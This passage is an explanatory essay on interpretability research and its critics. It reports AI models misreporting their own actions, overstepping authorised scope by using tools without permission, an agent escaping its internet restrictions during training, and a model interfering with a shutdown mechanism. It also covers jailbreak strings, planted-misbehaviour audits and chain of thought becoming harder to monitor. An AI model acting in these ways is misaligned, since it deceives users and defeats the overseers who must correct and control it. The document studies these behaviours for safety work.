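
In September 2026, OpenAI faced a mild version of the choice in Nanda's entry. It had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its most advanced model, in October. On 28 September it said it would not, because the model had done badly in internal safety tests.

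Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, which carries the Wall Street Journal's report, describes two ways in which the model was worse than its predecessor. The first was deception. The model wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. The second was what OpenAI calls scope authorization. The model would continue a task without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe. Testers can detect both faults by comparing what a model did with what it was told to do and what it said it had done. As reported, these were tests of behaviour, so the decision to scrap the release is not evidence that interpretability can show that a model is unsafe.

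OpenAI's pause of GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence about what happens after a warning. The company withheld a commercially valuable model over faults far less serious than a plan to kill people, contrary to what the pessimistic readers of Nanda's list had expected. But the decision was easier than the one Shah had in mind, because OpenAI could keep selling GPT-6 Astra, which had problems of its own. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. Comparing each model with the one before it can reveal that an update has made things worse, but a fault that both models share will not show up as a decline.

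OpenAI also had some idea of what had gone wrong. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told reporters that there was a trade-off between keeping a model within its authorised scope and preventing "laziness", or giving up when a task becomes difficult. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* also reports that the new model was less lazy than earlier ones. This is the kind of understanding that Steiner said a second attempt needs, although it concerns a balance between two behaviours and not the model's goals.

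OpenAI said it would concentrate on making future models safer. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company launched GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, about seven weeks after shelving GPT-6.1. OpenAI promoted the new model as more efficient and better at following users' directions in documents and spreadsheets. The article gives no results for the two tests that GPT-6.1 failed, so it is unclear whether OpenAI removed the faults or reduced them to a level it would accept.

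Its competitors stayed in the market in the meantime. Anthropic had joined OpenAI in calling for the industry to slow down, and both had said they would moderate their own pace. But when GPT-6.2 appeared, Anthropic was days away from selling shares to the public, and OpenAI was advertising that the new model beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost. Others in the industry rejected the case for a slowdown altogether. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, called warnings of extinction "doomsday narratives". A company can evidently withhold one update for seven weeks and remain competitive, but staying out of the market until someone had solved an alignment problem would be much harder.

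A separate incident that month, involving a model other than GPT-6.1 Astra, came closer to Nanda's idea of auditing a training run. On 20 September, an agent that OpenAI was training to work offline found a gap in its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system flagged this after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models and promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*).

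By mid-November OpenAI had cut off the models' internet access and resumed training. This was a sensible response to a monitoring alert, and it didn't require anyone to understand why the agent had looked for a way out. But it removed only the opportunity, so a model trained without internet access could still have the same tendency to exceed its instructions, and users will want many of its successors to have that access.

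## Do simpler methods do the same job?

OpenAI found both of GPT-6.1 Astra's faults, and no one has reported that it looked inside the model to do so. Sceptics have argued since 2022 that researchers can get most of the expected benefits of interpretability without looking inside models, sooner and with fewer resources. This objection applies even if interpretability works, because a tool that does everything its inventors hoped is still a waste of their time if they could have got the same answer by asking the model.

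### Psychology instead of neuroscience

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research made a friendly version of the argument in *The case for becoming a black-box investigator of language models* in May 2022. Interpretability researchers often compare their work to neuroscience, but people also learn about the mind from psychology. Shlegeris proposed that more people study models purely through their behaviour. They would spend a lot of time with a model, check whether it correctly completes "Grass is green, egg yolk is", and compare models of different sizes. He wanted to know, for example, how much less reliably a model repeats a name it last saw 100 tokens ago than one it last saw 50 tokens ago.

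Shlegeris didn't present this as a rival to interpretability. His team was reverse engineering a small version of GPT-2, and he thought it much easier to look for a mechanism after learning which behaviour needed explaining. He also hoped that investigators would find inputs that make a model misbehave, so that developers could train against them, though he wouldn't have relied on this alone. One reader asked how it could help with deception, which a model's behaviour may not reveal. Another expected knowledge of particular models to be useless within months, when new ones replaced them. Shlegeris suspected that some of it would carry over, because larger models seem to learn the features of English in roughly the same order, but he admitted that he generally had no idea.

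### Casper's engineer

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher at MIT, was more critical. In a series of 12 posts that began with *The Engineer’s Interpretability Sequence (EIS) I* in February 2023, he judged the field by whether engineers could use its results, and concluded that they mostly could not.

*EIS II* contains an invented story based on a real failure in 2015, when Google's image software labelled black people as gorillas. In the story, Alice, a brilliant interpretability researcher, finds the neurons responsible and supports her account with five kinds of evidence. Somebody edits the model based on her findings, and it starts labelling gorillas as people. Bob, who knows nothing about neural networks, notices that the training data contains very few black people, adds more and retrains the model, which mostly fixes the problem. Casper used the story to argue that researchers should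 not judge difficult methods more leniently than easy ones. A reader pointed out that Google's actual remedy, still in place in 2018, was to stop the software from labelling anything as a gorilla.

Casper also gave real examples, such as the images Olah's team generated to study neurons. Other researchers asked people to predict a neuron's responses and found that ordinary photographs that activated the neuron helped people more than the generated images did. A reader replied that a generated image can show which part of the photographs the neuron responds to. Casper agreed that the images were a useful addition, but thought it would have been much better to test them on a task from the start.

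He also objected to researchers' choice of problems. People can write a short program to add numbers or copy text, so they can easily guess what a network trained to do so has learned. But they use neural networks for problems where nobody can write the program. He proposed that an explanation should count only if it can be used to predict how a model will handle new inputs, to make an edit that works, or to replace the model with something simpler. As a first test, he trained two small networks to follow secret rules and challenged others to recover them. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved both within months, although these were also toy problems.

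One reader compared interpretability to early electric cars, which were worse than petrol cars in nearly every way and improved because people judged them separately for a time. This is a fair argument for being patient with research in a young field, but not for relying on its results, and Casper's main concern was with methods that people had already begun to describe as a route to safety. He still thought that work on inner mechanisms was the key to finding hidden faults such as deception, and that reverse engineering circuits by hand was only one way to do that work.

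### Segerie's substitutes

Segerie generalized the complaint in August 2023 in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, writing that whatever people want to do with interpretability, they can probably do it better without it. He added that the field pursues too many aims at once, when each would benefit from direct work, and that its results could do harm. He said he had deliberately erred towards overstating his claims so that readers would have something precise to dispute.

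He then went through Nanda's list entry by entry. He accepted the force-multiplier argument, but only if the other theories worked, and he thought that almost none of them did. For many of the rest he named something more direct. He recommended outreach and governance work for the theories about society, and other substitutes for the technical ones:

| What Nanda hoped interpretability would do | What Segerie preferred |
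|---|---|
| Audit a finished model | Talk to the model and grade its behaviour, as testers already do |
| Improve human feedback | Reward each step of a model's written reasoning, or study its psychology |
| Predict future systems | Read the papers at the main machine learning conferences |
| Extract what a model knows | Ask it to reason step by step |

He guessed that if DeepMind announced tomorrow that it had caught a model deceiving people, it would have used prompting to do it. He had organised two hackathons on models that learn misleading correlations and encouraged the participants to use interpretability, but nobody did. The makers of the image generator Stable Diffusion had built their filter by measuring how closely each picture's representation resembled a list of forbidden concepts. In 2023, researchers found strings of text that made leading chatbots ignore their safety training,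 without interpreting any model.

The last two examples support a weaker conclusion than his. The filter compares representations that a neural network has computed, and the researchers who attacked the chatbots used the gradients of openly available models to find their strings. Neither method required understanding a circuit, but both used information from inside a network. The examples suggest that people can do useful things with a model's internals before they understand them, but not that they can ignore the internals.

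Segerie knew that talking to a model would not expose a skilled deceiver, so he proposed preventing such models from developing. He didn't expect a network to plan a takeover in a single pass from input to output. He thought the first systems with human-level ability would have to write out their reasoning, which people could then read. Fabien Roger, whose analysis he was following, gave the assumptions behind this plan a 20% chance of being true, and Segerie gave them about 60%. Segerie also thought developers could improve those odds, for example by keeping models from hiding messages in innocent-looking text. In a more radical version of the plan, several weaker models would do the work of one strong one and communicate in plain English, though he expected this to be very hard to engineer.

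The technical projects he favoured included training models to behave well when researchers disturb their activations, building small deceptive models to study, and producing work that regulators could use. His broader plan was to slow AI down through a culture of safety, wait a couple of decades and then reconsider. He did not want interpretability research to stop. But in June 2023, 14 of the 16 final projects in one training programme for new safety researchers were about interpretability, and he thought many of those researchers could reduce risk more by doing something else.

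### Two replies

Richard Ngo strongly disagreed with asking scientists to name the uses of basic research in advance. He argued that nobody could have described the applications of electricity before knowing what it was, and that Galileo would have struggled to justify astronomy on practical grounds. He thought interpretability was worth doing simply because it was clearly the best bet for a principled understanding of deep learning. He also thought alignment researchers spent too much time reasoning backwards from the outcome they wanted, and should instead follow lines of work that give useful feedback. He rejected Segerie's contrast between interpretability and systems that are safe by design, because designers would need to know what happens inside a network. But he agreed that too many junior researchers were probably choosing interpretability.

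Segerie had anticipated the appeal to astronomy and rightly considered it too general, since it would justify almost any research, including research that never leads anywhere. But Ngo's condition about feedback narrows the appeal. Nanda's study of grokking had constant feedback, because researchers could remove a frequency from the network and see whether its answers got worse. A plan to list every feature in a commercial model provides much less feedback, since nobody knows what the complete list should contain.

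Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, giving his own opinion, defended interpretability as a source of new abilities for other alignment methods. One such method is debate, in which two AIs argue for different answers and a person judges between them. If each debater could make verifiable claims about what the other was thinking about, it could criticise the other's real reasoning as well as its stated arguments, though Shah was unsure how much this would add beyond cross-examination. If researchers could identify the consideration that decided a model's answer, they could look for situations in which the model gets that consideration wrong. Researchers could also use interpretability after a serious incident to check whether the cause was deception, a badly specified goal or ignorance of a fact.

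Shah preferred projects that pushed the limits of what the tools could do to projects chosen by working backwards from these uses, because he thought it very hard to predict what several more years of research would make possible. He had become less excited about tracing circuits by hand on artificial tasks and more interested in practical problems, such as fixing a fault in a model. He didn't expect interpretability to beat the alternatives at these yet, but a practical task "keeps you honest", because a researcher who has misunderstood the model will fail at it.

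Shah also thought that two of Segerie's objections would count against most alignment research. Any method for building aligned models might help make them more capable, and a model might learn to cheat any method that developers train it against. Shah suggested that Segerie was really arguing for a very long pause. This is a good reply to those two objections, but it doesn't answer the claim about cost, which researchers can settle only by running the methods side by side.

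### What happened when researchers compared them?

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, ran the broadest comparison. They took 500 concepts for each of four layers in two of Google's Gemma models and set two tasks. In detection, a method had to recognise texts that contain the concept. In steering, it had to make the model work the concept into its answers to unrelated requests. A second language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for how well it included the concept ($c$), followed the request ($i$) and read as fluent English ($f$), and the overall score was

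$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, but a zero on any of the three ratings makes the whole score zero. A method therefore can't score well by forcing the Golden Gate Bridge into every sentence until the text is incoherent. The table gives averages over both models. Detection scores are AUROC, where random guessing scores 0.5.

| Method | What it does | Detection | Steering |
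|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Asks a language model to look for the concept, or to include it | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | Fine-tunes a small set of added weights | Not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Learns one direction in the activations for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | Subtracts average activations without the concept from those with it | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Uses the feature whose label matches the concept | 0.695 | 0.165 |
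| Linear probe | Learns a direction that separates the two kinds of text | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | Ignores the model and counts words | 0.914 | Not applicable |

Sparse autoencoders lost on both tasks, even though the concepts came from a list of labels for their own features. Bad labels explain part of this. When the researchers used labelled examples to choose the feature, detection rose to 0.917, but steering got no better. The linear probe was among the best methods for detection and the worst for steering, so a direction that helps detect a concept is not necessarily one the model uses to produce it. Counting words worked almost as well for detection as reading activations, probably because the test texts were easy to recognise from their vocabulary, so the detection scores should be treated with some caution.

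Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, partly rebutted the result. They suspected that poor labels had lowered the autoencoders' scores, so they labelled features by matching them with the tags on posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. A feature that was active mainly in posts tagged "baseball" got that label. With features chosen this way, steering came close to the LoRA score, while randomly chosen features with their official labels did about as badly as before. But Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the best matches, whereas AxBench tested particular concepts, so a developer might not find a good feature for the concept they need. Prompting also improved with the simpler labels and still scored higher than steering.

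They thought comparing steering with prompting was somewhat unfair to steering, since companies train models to follow prompts. They called steering "controlled damage". The unfairness is irrelevant to someone who wants a poem about baseball, but it matters more for safety, because an auditor can't rely on telling a model to forget that it is being tested. The auditor can instead suppress the model's representation of being tested, as Anthropic did.

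In early 2025, Kantamneni and colleagues tested probes on more than 100 datasets, under conditions in which they expected autoencoder features to help, such as very few examples or many wrong labels. Probes that used the features sometimes did better than ordinary methods on a single dataset. But adding them to a set of ordinary methods, and picking whichever method did best in validation, gave no consistent advantage over choosing among the ordinary methods alone.

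In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team, with Nanda and Shah among the authors, reported similar results on a practical problem, detecting harmful requests. An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect, even on kinds of requests not seen in training. A single autoencoder feature was not enough. A probe that used about 20 features fitted the training data but did clearly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar requests. Probes trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations also did worse on unfamiliar requests, which suggests that the reconstruction had lost some of the relevant information. The team decided to give autoencoder research a lower priority. AI Frontiers described this as deprioritising mechanistic interpretability in general, but the decision applied only to autoencoder research.

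The probes that won both tests are themselves a white-box method, because training one requires access to the model's activations. The results are therefore strong evidence against the resource-intensive plan of first decomposing a model into features, but hardly any evidence against studying a model's internals. Segerie's rule was about interpretability as a whole, so the results confirm only part of it.

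Audits provide better evidence for his position. *AuditBench* (2026) contains 56 language models with 14 kinds of planted misbehaviour, such as secret political loyalties, which the models don't reveal when asked. An AI agent investigated them with different sets of tools. White-box tools sometimes helped, but the agent did best with black-box tools, especially those in which another model wrote varied prompts for the model being audited. Some tools that worked well on their own did not help the agent, apparently because it could not use their output well. Planted faults may be unusually easy to expose by prompting, so the ranking of the tools could change for faults that arose on their own.

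One would most like to see interpretability succeed on faults that nobody planted. Christopher Potts, who helped to create AxBench, looked for such a case in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025) and did not find one. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic that year, people noticed it from the model's answers, and OpenAI changed the model's training and system prompt. As far as is publicly known, nobody identified a circuit responsible for the sycophancy. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, a guide to the field's many techniques, says that attempts to use feature dictionaries for tasks such as lie detection generally failed to beat simpler methods. It adds that the field is starting to feel exciting again.

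### Choosing the problem first

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, explains why Nanda's team had moved away from trying to reverse engineer models completely. The team now starts with a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, then picks a task on which it can measure progress. For example, researchers who want to uncover hidden goals might test their methods on models deliberately given such goals. The team tries the simplest method first and turns to a complicated one only if that fails. It still does exploratory research, but sets a time limit and tests the results at the end.

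Sometimes simpler methods can explain a model's behavior without interpretability. In 2025 two members of the team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro had interfered with a mechanism for shutting it down in another group's experiment. The interference looked like an instinct for self-preservation. They read the model's written reasoning and varied its instructions, without needing to examine its activations. The interference disappeared once they stated clearly in the instructions that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the task.

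In its new approach, Nanda's team conceded much of what Casper and Segerie had said but kept Shah's idea that practical tasks are a check on understanding. However, a team that always takes the quickest route to a measurable result may never build the deeper tools that harder problems require. Within days, Leo Gao of OpenAI argued in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that full understanding was still worth pursuing. Both approaches can be right if different people follow them, and Nanda's team did not ask the whole field to change.

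In 2026, Orgad, Barez and colleagues proposed a similar standard for the whole field in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*. They call research actionable if its insights "inform or guide actions toward non-interpretability objectives", and they count only actions that people would not otherwise have taken. They rate research on how precisely it specifies the action and how well anyone has tested whether the action helps. Their checklist asks researchers to name the problem and the people who will use the result, carry out the proposed action themselves, and beat ordinary baselines such as prompting and fine-tuning. They accept exploratory research, but think journals and conferences reward new methods too much and useful ones too little. Even at a 2025 workshop devoted to actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submissions had at least one reviewer who complained that the work was not actionable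 enough.

The hardest condition to meet in Orgad and colleagues' standard is that people would not otherwise have acted. The fastest team's success in Anthropic's hidden-objective audit would not qualify, because an ordinary search worked equally well. Orgad and colleagues are less strict with some of their own examples. They count the study in which grandmasters learned from AlphaZero as well validated, although it had no control group. If applied consistently, their standard would do for each project what a theory of impact was supposed to do for the field, and it would also require someone to compare the result with that of a simpler method.

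### When a model's reasoning gets harder to read

The simpler methods may become less effective. Segerie's best substitute for interpretability was reading a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, which works only while that reasoning remains informative. Training can make it less informative, as it did in the experiment by Baker and colleagues. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought had become harder to monitor.

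Keeping models' reasoning readable may still be possible, and Segerie had said that developers would have to work at it. But his 60% was a bet that they would succeed, and OpenAI's report makes that look less likely. Interpretability won't necessarily work where reading a model's reasoning fails. A probe doesn't depend on what the model writes, but training can make a probe misleading too.

If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, Potts would rely in the near term on large teams of people and AIs trying to make the model misbehave. He would also invest seriously in interpretability for the long term, because he expected those tests to start failing as the stakes rose and situations became more adversarial.

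## Can interpretability research increase the danger?

Potts's advice to invest in interpretability for the long term assumes that the research does no harm in the meantime. In *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability*, Nanda listed only benefits. The analysis of July 2022 covered the harm that might follow from each theory, but most of the debate came in 2023, when Segerie argued that supporters should explain why the benefits outweigh the harms. He and other critics worried that discoveries about how models work would help companies build more capable ones, that researchers would trust wrong explanations, and that interpretability would draw people and credibility away from other safety work.

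The worry that interpretability could advance capabilities follows from an argument in its favor. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* lists deliberate design as a benefit of interpretability, but engineers who know why a model works can make it more powerful as well as safer.

### From induction heads to new architectures

The best-documented case began with induction heads, the attention heads that find where the current token occurred earlier and predict what followed it. Attention is expensive because every token compares itself with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the cost. State space models avoid this by reading the tokens in order and updating a running state:

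$$x_i = A x_{i-1} + B u_i$$

Here $u_i$ is the current input and $A$ determines what the model keeps from earlier inputs. The amount of computation grows only slightly faster than the length of the text, but in 2022 these models were clearly worse at language than transformers.

In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) used two artificial tasks to find out why. In the induction task, a model must name the token that followed a special marker earlier in the sequence. In associative recall, it is given pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1", then "a", and must output "2". Olsson and colleagues had argued that abilities like these account for most in-context learning. The table shows small models' results on the two tasks and larger models' perplexity on ordinary web text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is in effect choosing between, so lower is better.

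| Model | Induction task | Associative recall | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5% | 25% | – |
| S4D (state space model) | 35.6% | 86% | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces (state space model) | 6.8% | 78% | 24.0 |
| H3 (the new design) | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 100% | 100% | 20.6 |
| Gated State Spaces with two attention layers | – | – | 19.8 |
| H3 with two attention layers | – | – | 19.6 |

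Fu and colleagues concluded that existing state space models lacked two abilities: remembering what came after a particular token, and comparing tokens from different parts of a text. They designed the H3 layer to provide both:

$$Q \odot \mathrm{SSM}_{\text{diag}}\big(\mathrm{SSM}_{\text{shift}}(K) \odot V\big)$$

As in attention, the model computes $Q$, $K$ and $V$ from each token, and $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The inner state space model moves information about each token to the next position, so the layer can store "2" because the token before it was "a". The outer one keeps "2" in memory for the rest of the text, and multiplying by $Q$ retrieves it when "a" appears again. This closely resembles the circuit behind an induction head, which also starts by copying information about each token to the next position.

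In *Hyena Hierarchy*, Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) generalised the H3 layer, using a larger set of tasks "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability". Their model matched a transformer of 335 million parameters with 20% less computation, and the new layer ran 100 times as fast as attention on sequences of 64,000 tokens. As *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* (2023) points out, Poli and colleagues acknowledged that their work would not have been possible without research on how transformers work internally.

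Interpretability seems to have made a real but limited contribution to H3. It gave the designers a test that took little compute and exposed a weakness, and a reason to think that the weakness mattered for ordinary text. Gated State Spaces trailed the transformer by 3.4 points of perplexity, and H3 closed 3.0 of them. But state space models came from other research, as did linear attention, a form of attention that needs less compute and loosely inspired H3. When both models included two ordinary attention layers, which can already do both tasks in the test, H3's lead over Gated State Spaces fell from 3.0 points to 0.2. The hybrid H3 was the version that Fu and colleagues scaled up to 2.7 billion parameters.

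In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Hobbhahn and Chan (2023) knew of two capabilities papers for which the study of induction heads had been a core motivation, and the papers' authors had confirmed this. They thought that studies of particular networks had otherwise led to very few gains in capabilities. Lawrence Chan, an alignment researcher, later said that as far as he knew no such gain had persisted as models grew. That was reasonable in 2023, but in December of that year Tri Dao, who had helped design H3, and Albert Gu released Mamba, a state space model that builds on the H3 layer. Companies have since released language models that combine layers of this kind with attention. Interpretability accounts for even less of those models, because many other ideas went into them.

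### Gains in 2025 and 2026

Potts defends interpretability partly by pointing to the gains it has produced, saying that the study of attention sinks and outlier values led to "numerous fundamental improvements". Attention sinks are tokens, often the first in a text, that attention heads weight heavily even though the tokens contain little useful information. Outlier values are a few activations far larger than the rest, which make a model harder to compress. Neither discovery required reverse engineering a whole circuit.

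Some of the training experiments described earlier also improved performance. Fel and colleagues at Goodfire made a bird classifier more accurate, and Prasad and colleagues got a language model to make fewer false claims. Goodfire's *on optimism for interpretability* describes the aim as moving to "intentionally designed systems", close to Olah's idea of deliberate design. A model that makes fewer mistakes is safer to rely on, but companies can also sell it for more kinds of work, so at least for this kind of work, there may be no way to get the safety benefit without the commercial one.

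Segerie gave a weaker example, the logit lens, a technique for reading a model's provisional prediction of the next token from one of its middle layers. Other researchers have used a very similar method to make models run faster, but their paper didn't cite the logit lens, so they may have thought of it independently. Counting every improvement that resembles an interpretability finding can overstate the field's influence. None of these examples suggests that interpretability explains much of the progress in AI since 2022. Hobbhahn and Chan thought that most earlier advances had come from trial and error and from broad insights, but that interpretability might contribute more once it caught up with the most advanced models.

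### Should researchers publish what they find?

Soares supported interpretability research but did not think all of it should stay public indefinitely. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023), he guessed that the field was not yet close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities, and that secrecy would slow its growth. But if researchers learned enough to make a real difference to safety, he expected them to stumble on serious capability improvements first, and thought they would need to work in private from then on. He wanted a network across organisations whose members would share their findings freely with each other and promise not to use them to advance capabilities. He thought it much more important that researchers working directly on capabilities keep their results private.

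This plan works only if researchers recognise a dangerous finding before they publish it, because they can't take it back. Experience may not help them much. Hobbhahn and Chan expected a few findings to have most of the impact, so someone who has harmlessly published five minor results has learned little about the risk from a major one. They recommended judging each project separately. Finding another circuit carries very little risk, whereas a fundamental insight into how networks work could change how companies build them. Researchers would first show the riskiest results to a few trusted people, and would publish the safest ones widely. Hobbhahn and Chan also suggested keeping some tests for deception secret, so that companies couldn't train their models to pass every test.

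One reader thought that publishing was clearly right because so few people work on interpretability and so many on capabilities. A reader of the H3 case study drew the opposite conclusion from the same imbalance, arguing that the larger group, which also has the easier problem, would make more use of any discovery. Who is right depends on what share of each group a finding would help, which nobody has measured. To use invented numbers, suppose there are 100 safety researchers and 10,000 capabilities researchers, and a finding doubles the output of 20 safety researchers and 200 capabilities researchers. Ten times as many capabilities researchers benefit, but safety research speeds up by 20% and capabilities research by only 2%. Publishing would then mean that more safety research was done before powerful AI arrived, although it would arrive slightly sooner. If the finding instead helped 3,000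 capabilities researchers, publishing would do more harm than good.

Lucius Bushnaq thought interpretability had been harmless so far mainly because it was still so bad. He thought aligning a language model would require understanding it well enough to write a C program by hand that was roughly as good as GPT-2. He expected anyone who understood that much to see how to build far more capable systems too, and wanted researchers to set up confidentiality agreements before they needed them. Nanda also expected real understanding to help with both safety and capabilities. But he feared that secrecy would paralyse a young field, and he cared more about which projects people chose than about whether they published the results. Casper agreed that researchers should often avoid work that is too risky to publish. He added that techniques for making networks more interpretable usually make them perform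 worse.

A reader of Soares's post gave the best argument against secrecy. Interpretability also produces software, and software improves because thousands of people use it, report problems and fix them. The reader would accept capabilities arriving six months earlier if every developer could then easily look inside their own models. This is a good reason to publish tools, but Soares was mainly concerned about insights, and researchers could keep a dangerous insight private while sharing most of their software.

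### Explanations that only seem right

Segerie recalled spending five hours on the mathematics of induction heads and then overestimating how much he understood. He feared that researchers would similarly think they were getting guarantees about a model when they were getting very few. One of his examples was ROME, a method for editing facts in language models.

Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues tried to find out where a GPT model stores facts. They gave it a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and scrambled its representation of "Space Needle" until the model no longer answered "Seattle". Then they restored the original activations in one part of the model at a time to see which parts brought the answer back. MLP layers near the middle of the model had a large effect. In 2022 they introduced ROME, a method that changes the weights of one such layer, and used it to make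 the model say that the Eiffel Tower was in Rome.

The explanation seemed convincing, and it passed one of Casper's tests because it led to an edit that worked. But in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Peter Hase and colleagues compared the two steps across many facts and found that knowing which layers restored a fact barely helped predict which layer was best to edit. Researchers could change a fact by editing a layer where the first step had not located it. A successful edit was therefore very weak evidence that the fact had been stored in the edited layer. An auditor who made the same mistake about deception might edit one layer, see the model behave well, and wrongly conclude that the source of the deception was gone.

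In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues describe two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour. A third study found that both were partly correct, but that their methods were too inconsistent to compare directly. Lan and colleagues want the field to develop shared guidelines through continuous review, because it has no standard way to audit its experiments.

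They also report that people who build medical AI and autonomous systems make little use of interpretability because they can't certify that its findings are valid. For these users, too little confidence currently seems a bigger problem than too much. There seems to be no public case of a company releasing a dangerous model because it trusted a wrong explanation. The risk would increase if companies made interpretability a key part of their release decisions, as Amodei expects Anthropic to do.

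### Do too many newcomers choose interpretability?

Segerie's figure of 14 interpretability projects out of 16 came from ARENA, a programme that teaches technical skills to people entering AI safety. He had other evidence that newcomers favoured the field. Interpretability hackathons run by Apart Research, which organises events for safety researchers, drew 3.12 times as many participants as its other technical hackathons. At three bootcamps that his organisation had helped run, every student had started out interested in interpretability. Places to study it in a well-known mentoring programme were among the hardest to get, and he worried that people who tried hard and were rejected lost their motivation. He admitted that he had himself steered too many people towards the field.

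These figures show that interpretability was very popular with beginners in 2023, but not how many stayed in it. The 16 projects came from one group of students, who may have picked topics that suited a short course. The hackathon figure leaves out an event on governance. Segerie was less sure that too many senior researchers worked on interpretability, and nobody seems to have published a reliable figure for its share of all safety research. *Other interpretability*, an entry in an overview of AI safety research, estimates the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers, but it covers only work outside the main categories.

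Interpretability's popularity does harm only if it draws people away from more useful work. Segerie listed many alternatives, such as benchmarks and technical work for regulators, but said he wouldn't argue much for them. A critic complained in the discussion under *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* that he had merely asserted their value. The effect also depends on what the newcomers did before. A researcher at the University of Melbourne had colleagues who published many papers that safety researchers might consider capabilities work, and thought that recruiting them into interpretability would be progress. Nanda also called it a win when capabilities researchers switched to interpretability. Segerie's concern therefore applies mainly to people who had already decided to work on safety.

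He also suspected that some safety research at large companies served to make their capabilities research look acceptable. His main objection to interpretability was that it implicitly supports the idea that people must build powerful, dangerous AI and then align it. He would rather they didn't build it. Ngo strongly opposed arguments that researchers should hold back useful work because it might encourage others to act badly. He accepted that such arguments can be correct in theory, but thought that in practice "perfect is often the enemy of the good".

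Ngo's reply is strong when the harm comes from making people more comfortable about building AI, because almost any progress on safety could do that. It is less convincing in a case like H3, whose designers used interpretability findings directly. But other safety research can have the same effect. Casper pointed out that training on human feedback, which alignment researchers had helped to develop, was already changing the world, and that people were only then asking whether it had done more good than harm.
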